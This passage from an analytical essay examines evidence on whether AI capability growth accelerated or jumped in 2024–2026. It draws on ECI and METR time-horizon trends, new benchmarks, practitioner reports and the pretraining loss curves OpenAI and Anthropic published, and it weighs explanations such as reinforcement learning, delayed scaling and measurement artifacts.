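where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Hours mean something outside the formula, which ECI points do not. But hours are a strange measure of ability. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to hours, this one update would have been a larger advance than everything in AI before it. Researchers usually plot the logarithm instead, so that every doubling counts as the same amount of progress.

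The human times are also uncertain. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, unless METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

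### The trend breaks

| Measure | Date of the change | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score of any model | April 2024 | About 90% faster |
| Longest METR time horizon | October 2024 | About 40% faster |
| WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks | None found | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | October 2025 | About 1.9 times as fast |

The ECI and time-horizon dates come from Epoch AI. To identify the kind of change, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to the scores available at various dates and checked how well each predicted scores over the next six months. The measures were the ECI, the time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML. On the first three, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they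 answer, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning. Their line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

ECI scores give an idea of the size of the jump to this higher starting point. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work as one. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The gap between the two releases equals about four months of progress at the faster rate, or nine at the slower one. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and models from different companies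 differ in more than reasoning.

This is a real candidate for a jump across tasks, but it is small. Most of the evidence for it comes from programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Scores on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, kept rising along one straight line. Developers had not focused on that setup in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a modest change.

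METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

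The same update also covered work that needs judgment, where models are improving but started from well behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to argue that models passed a shared threshold in 2024 or 2025 if they still do so much better on day-long programming tasks than on short tasks that need judgment. Someone who expects such a threshold can reply that models haven't reached it yet.

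### Whether Anthropic's scores jumped or steepened

The most recent trend break appears in data from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and saw results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

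The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores reflected, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can do little to decide between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

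A single strong family of models could also produce much of this pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one can argue from public models alone that scores jumped with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

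Scores from later models help distinguish a steeper slope from a one-off jump. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year. If the slope steepened to 29 points a year, the score would rise 14.5 points in six months. A one-off jump of 7 points with no change in slope would produce the same gain over that period. After a year, the steeper slope would have added 29 points, compared with 22 for the jump and the original slope combined.

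dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to compare the two. A jump alone fits poorly. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, and so does a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early Mythos became available. dprkay had to guess which unreleased models belonged to the Mythos family and allows that the whole pattern might be noise, since the error bars are very large. The combination is still more believable than either pure story. A faster slope explains the unreleased models, and it would be odd if a model as strong as Mythos had left no step at all.

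In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a milder version of the same ambiguity in METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks that models complete half the time, but on trend or a little below for the stricter horizon, which requires success on 80 percent of tasks.

### What could have caused the breaks

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best-supported cause of the change in 2024, because the timing fits and the gains are largest where reinforcement learning works best. But models also began thinking for longer in the same few months, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

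It may also explain part of the change at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by separating the ECI scores by company. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and whichever was improving faster came to define the frontier, so the best overall scores did not speed up twice and end at four times the original rate. The blogger asks why the later break shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving at Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

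Epoch's published scores support the observation. These are rates between pairs of models, so they depend on which models one picks.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (March 2022 to May 2024) | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 to August 2025) | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2023 to June 2024) | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.1 (June 2024 to August 2025) | 12 |

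Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, well before the trend in its models' scores changed. Nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training long after first trying it. That is possible, but the scores alone don't show it.

The company-by-company record also helps test the suspicion, for which Lewis makes the case, that the 2024 break is a measurement error. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were good at. Epoch's formula corrects for the difference in sharpness only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. METR's tasks have a similar boundary, between a set of very short tasks and a set of longer ones, and models reached it at about the time the trend bent. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore agree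 because they share a flaw. WeirdML, which has no such boundary, shows no break.

But a stretched scale should affect every company whose models pass through the stretched part. Anthropic's scores rose from 119 to 144 through the suspect range without speeding up, while OpenAI's sped up a lot. Measurement error could explain this difference only if the newer benchmarks favored OpenAI's models. They might have to some extent, since OpenAI had reasoning models first. Lewis's argument is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 90 percent, but a weaker reason to think that nothing changed.

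AI help with research can't have caused the 2024 break, because the models of the time weren't good enough. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst dates the acceleration to at least 18 months before researchers got useful help from coding models. Popst suspects the acceleration is temporary, because laboratories were expanding expensive new methods from a very low base and spending can't keep multiplying at that rate.

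METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, while other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed and the contributions add up, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. The 80 percent figure is a judgment based partly on interviews, and two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a major factor.

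A small experiment gives some independent support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as the others made in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the experiment covered only one task with an easily measured result, whereas much of AI research is deciding what to try.

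If new methods raised the slope, it should level off once developers have scaled them up, but it could keep rising if AI systems are speeding up their own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence makes such a feedback loop more likely, but still far from certain, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down. Better pretraining may also have contributed to the steeper slope, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026.

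### Steep rises on unfamiliar work

Tests of unfamiliar tasks are a useful check because composite scores could miss a sudden gain in tasks they barely cover. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small interactive games without telling it the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

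The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

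Both rises look like jumps, and we can use the repeated-success formula to check whether they are. In that formula, dividing the per-step error rate by k raises a success rate s to about s^(1/k) and makes the time horizon k times as long. The table shows the scores we would expect if the horizon had grown steadily.

| Test | Starting score | Time passed | Predicted, doubling every 7 months | Predicted, doubling every 3.6 months | Actual score |
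|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 13 months | 36% | 74% | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 1% | 8 months | 12% | 37% | 70.3% |

The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is close to what METR's old, slower trend would have produced, so no sudden change is needed to explain it. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose well beyond what even the faster trend would have produced. The formula is crude for both tests because it treats all projects or games as equally long. It suits ARC-AGI-3 less well because working out the rules of a game is not much like avoiding errors in a series of known steps.

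Training and setup may account for some of the excess. ARC-AGI-3 was a prominent public target from its release, so developers had eight months to train models on similar games. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than without it. Changing the surrounding software can evidently shift the score as much as several months of progress. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are harder to train for directly because a person has to judge each result. The index is therefore better evidence about general competence, and it rose less steeply than the ARC-AGI-3 score.

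The two rises overlapped between March and November 2026, but there are too few measurements to tell whether they happened in the same weeks. Claude Opus 5.5, from September, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so there was at least one intermediate level between 2.5 and 41.3 percent. Opus 5.5 is a cheaper kind of model than Fable 5.2, which partly explains the gap between their scores. Running every major release since early 2026 on both tests would show whether the steep parts of the two rises coincide.

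### When models became useful

People who use the models every day report sudden changes. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the first to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's new coding models came out. Until then, he had corrected coding agents so often that they didn't clearly save him time, but with Opus 4.5 the result was usually right.

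No jump in the ECI matches this. Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, practically the same as GPT-5 in August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0 six days earlier. Anthropic's previous best was 146.4, so the improvement was good but ordinary. It was enough for Willison to rely on an agent instead of correcting it, but there is no reason to expect a broad average to rise faster at that point.

His second turning point, in June and July 2026, is more relevant to the threshold question because it wasn't about one skill. It came with Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with its hacking abilities blocked. He describes a class of models that can solve most problems by brute force if the user gives them a clear goal and the right tools. He gave two later models of this class access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimeters. It seems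 very unlikely that anyone trained them for that. The possible step in Anthropic's scores also comes from this family of models, so a user's impression and a broad measure at least point to the same models.

The date partly reflects release policy. Anthropic had Mythos by April, and US export controls blocked access to Fable 5 from three days after its June release until July, so people outside the company saw several months of progress all at once. Willison's third turning point, in September and October, was narrower. Models became good at 3D modeling and, with Opus 5.5, at making games that were fun to play. He doesn't know whether the laboratories trained for 3D skills deliberately, perhaps for use in robots, or got them as a side effect. As of late November, he was undecided whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth turning point.

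Three turning points in a year, two of them in particular kinds of work, look more like separate thresholds than a shared one. The turning point in the summer of 2026 is the exception because it may have been more general. Willison works mainly in software, where models have had the most training, so dated accounts from accountants, chemists and lawyers would help show whether the change reached their work at the same time.

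## Pretraining loss of OpenAI and Anthropic models since 2022

Until late 2026, outsiders could study loss curves only for research models and open models. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Anthropic replied with a curve of its own. Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change was much clearer at OpenAI. Both curves plot loss against date and omit each model's training compute, so they are weaker evidence than a scaling law.

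### Loss levels and the abilities that came with them

Pachocki wants perplexity to become a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He admits that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

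OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, a sensible choice because a model may already have seen any public text during training. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company used this kind of test for GPT-4.5, and it had used internal code when it forecast GPT-4's loss. The measure therefore predates OpenAI's 2026 results and was not invented to suit them.

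Pachocki associates abilities with several points on the curve. The table combines the levels given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with those in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens, which equals e^(−loss).

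| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it | When he made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Afterwards |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 | Afterwards |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | Afterwards |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | Afterwards |
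| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities | In advance |

Small differences in loss per token, such as the one in the third column between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics, compound over a passage. A fall of 0.15 nats per token makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about three million times as probable.

Only the last row is a prediction. It names no task, field or success rate, so almost any impressive result from a model at that level would seem to confirm it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on this axis. He had made much the same complaint about smooth curves in 2021, when he compared the gradualist argument to a shell game.

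The remark seems fair for the abilities on Pachocki's list. It would be too strong as a general claim about loss and ability, because Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which scores would start to rise on four benchmarks. But they needed an existing test and a training set for each benchmark, and nobody had those for research mathematics that no one had done yet.

The abilities may also have developed gradually, even though nobody predicted them. Pachocki's levels are the losses of particular finished models, and an ability could have been improving over several models before it produced a result worth announcing. Du and colleagues could locate thresholds in loss because they trained their models on the same text and tested many checkpoints. OpenAI's models with losses below 0.8, however, differ from GPT-4 in much more than loss, including years of work on reinforcement learning. A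 model with a loss of 0.76 but only GPT-4's post-training might not be able to do original mathematics.

### The break in February 2026

METR published its analysis two days after Pachocki's post. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham took the losses of 13 base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the fit. They left out an unreleased internal model. The lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and by about 0.156 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

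The multiple depends on how one draws the earlier line. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because loss did not fall steadily before 2026. It dropped by 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year apart. Mowshowitz points out that it then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 with a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI's next few models went back to about 0.90, and GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5's loss.

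The rate of 0.022 nats a year therefore averages one fast year with a long stall. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 nats a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, and the new rate is four times that. It is only about twice the rate in the year that led to GPT-4. The new rate is faster in all these comparisons, but "seven times faster" compares it with a period when OpenAI was hardly improving its base models.

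### Stored-up research and delayed scaling

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the stall explains most of the break. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described Spud, a pretrained model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates suggest the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another run. gw calls the stall explanation the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

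A rough calculation suggests that two years of ordinary progress would be enough to lower loss from 0.90 to 0.76. Under the compute law of the 2020 scaling study, that takes about 30 times as much compute. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, two missed years account for a factor of 16. Better methods also reduce the compute needed. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured by how much, using small models trained with each year's public data and model designs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for the same benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor is 44 over six years, or about 3.5 over two. Multiplying that by 16 gives 56, which is more than the 30 required.

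This calculation is only a plausibility check. The 2020 exponent comes from small models trained on web text, and if code has a high irreducible loss, the same fall in loss would take more compute. Patel and Han also trained with at most 10^19 operations, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Still, the calculation shows that loss can fall this steeply without anything strange happening inside the models.

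AI help with research is a less convincing explanation for the break. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and that its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. Most of that rise came after loss had begun to fall faster. AI help could still have helped sustain the faster decline, and separating the two causes would require knowing how much compute each model used. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the curve as evidence of continued progress, and he too would like to see it plotted against training compute.

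### Whether the measurement could have made the bend

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it cut the held-out code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91.

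An uncorrected tokenizer change of this size would have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measured in the newer tokens, GPT-3.5's loss would have been 1.04, and loss would have fallen by an average of about 0.037 nats a year up to the end of 2025. The 2026 rate would then be roughly four times the earlier one. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it could have made the early part of the curve too flat but could not have caused a steep fall in 2026.

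The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artifact. One of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured loss on code, while newer models train more heavily on code. Doubling the share of code in the training mix would probably lower the loss on code even if the model learned nothing more about history or medicine. The loss could also be misleadingly low if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the held-out code, because later models trained on similar output would predict it more easily.

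Ivanov tested part of this on 19 open models. He measured their losses on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous collection, using only material newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and his estimates of progress hardly changed with the choice of mixture. This supports using code as a measure, at least for models whose developers were not optimizing for this particular kind of code. He could not run the same check on OpenAI's models.

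OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. This affects the measured size of the bend less than it might seem, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. Interpreting the bend is harder, since a few hundred unusual files could respond to a change in training in a way that most text would not. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, and the steepening of Anthropic's curve supports him. A similar curve on medical papers, court decisions and novels would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI's models had improved at everything.

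### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling study, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed Pachocki's disclosure, and objected to basing a limit on loss. The two companies measured loss on different text with different code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, not the levels. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

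That contrast fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. A shared cause alone, such as better coding agents, should have bent both companies' curves by similar amounts, while OpenAI's recovery from its stall alone should not have bent Anthropic's curve at all. Most likely, both companies accelerated modestly, and OpenAI's recovery added to its acceleration.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, lists three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the training or the evaluation format. A limit would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,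 2026) adds from the same reply that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have a terrible loss. In a mild version, one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. This would raise its loss by about 0.014 nats, enough to cancel more than half a year of OpenAI's progress at the old rate. There is no sign that either company did this, and neither had a reason to before the disclosures.

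Pachocki had already named several of these difficulties. Larsen and colleagues count four in his post: comparing laboratories is hard, loss doesn't correspond to evaluations one could act on, it doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development. Kaplan would rather track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

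### A broad gain at the same loss

The most useful part of Kaplan's reply for the threshold question compares loss with ability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are OpenAI's early reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and o3 the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002 nats, a difference too small to mean anything. At the pace before April 2024, the best ECI score would have needed two and a half to three years to rise that much. Lorica puts much of the gain down to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 got there the other way. Its loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, an improvement larger than OpenAI's average for a year at the time, and its score was only 10 points higher. Anyone who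 ranked these four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, 12 points behind o3 in ability.

Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140.

Some of this is true by construction. Pretraining loss describes the base model, before reinforcement learning, so if o3 started from a base model much like GPT-4o's, their losses had to be similar. But the timing of the measurement is only part of the problem. According to overfeed.news' summary, Pachocki notes that reasoning in writing does not reduce a model's perplexity. Being good at working through hard problems does not necessarily make a person much better at guessing the next word of someone else's text, and the same is evidently true of language models.

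The earlier figure from Ivanov, that open reasoning models improve about half as fast at equal perplexity, comes from a regression of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

with losses adjusted so that the tokenizer makes no difference. The fitted value of c is 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The fit explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but 19 models are not many, and results for a single developer's models can differ a good deal.

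The broad improvement from GPT-4o to o3 did not appear in pretraining loss curves, so smooth curves now look like weaker evidence against a generality threshold. If such a threshold depends on reinforcement learning, or on how well a model uses time to think, a model could cross it without any change in pretraining loss.

The 22-point gain was probably not such a threshold itself, because o1 came in between, with 15.5 of the points, and the gains were largest in mathematics and programming. But it does bear on a question Christiano asked Yudkowsky in 2021, whether loss curves should look distinctive when general competence arrives. It shows that they need not, at least for gains that come after pretraining.

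### A steeper loss curve without a jump in scores

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster, but ability scores did not visibly speed up. METR finds no trend break around that date in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* did find an acceleration in the ECI, but dates it to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

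Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note described by Techkoll. They suggest that a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively it uses a large number of output tokens. A model that uses many tokens effectively can work through a problem at length, detect mistakes and try again. Getting better at this can raise scores even if loss hardly changes, and the ECI and METR's index both let models use output tokens freely. The contribution of each factor to the scores of OpenAI's models has changed over time.

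This could hide a break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2025 a better base model added 1 point to the score and better use of output added 13, and that in 2026 each added 7. The score would rise 14 points in both years, even though the base model improved seven times as fast in 2026.

| Year | From better prediction | From better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
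| 2026 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The total rises at the same rate in both years, although one of its causes has sped up sevenfold. The other cause must therefore have slowed down at about the same time, which would be quite a coincidence if the two were unrelated. They may be connected, because a company has limited compute and a limited number of good researchers, and those it moves to pretraining can't work on reinforcement learning. METR presents the note as unfinished work with less review than its reports, and it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

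The scores may also simply be too imprecise to show a modest change so soon. If broad ability had been rising by 14 points a year and the rate had risen by a quarter in February, the best score nine months later would be only 2.6 points above the old trend. The uncertainty for a model near the top of the scale can exceed that. A doubling of the rate would have added 10.5 points, which should be visible. Because the ECI trend follows the best model from any company, it can also miss a change at OpenAI when a competitor leads. And it may take time for reinforcement learning to make full use of a better base model.

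Researchers could test METR's hypothesis fairly easily by giving OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026 the same questions and requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning. If METR is right, these scores should start rising faster in early 2026, while scores with unlimited output do not. If neither set of scores starts rising faster, the fall in loss probably reflects OpenAI's code more than general ability.

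### A faster approach, if there is anything to approach

The break in OpenAI's loss is a change of slope on one kind of text, and broad ability scores did not jump with it, so it does not look like the crossing of a generality threshold. It is also weak evidence that a threshold is near, because the best explanation so far is that OpenAI resumed scaling and applied two years of research at once. New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity did appear during the steep part of the curve. But programs can check results more easily in these two fields than in most others, and people matched the abilities to loss levels only afterwards.

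The break matters to anyone who already thinks that a threshold exists somewhere on the loss axis, because loss now falls faster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a threshold lies between 0.76 and 0.60 nats, with every point in that range equally likely. A developer now at 0.76 would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching it within a year if loss falls by 0.022 nats a year, and a nearly 20 percent chance if it falls by 0.156. The faster decline would leave people less time to notice warning signs and respond, though it doesn't make a threshold more likely to exist.

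The faster rate may not last. If OpenAI has mostly been catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used its backlog, perhaps at the 0.04 nats a year it averaged between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. A developer starting at a loss of 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, but would need a year and a half at 0.04 nats a year.
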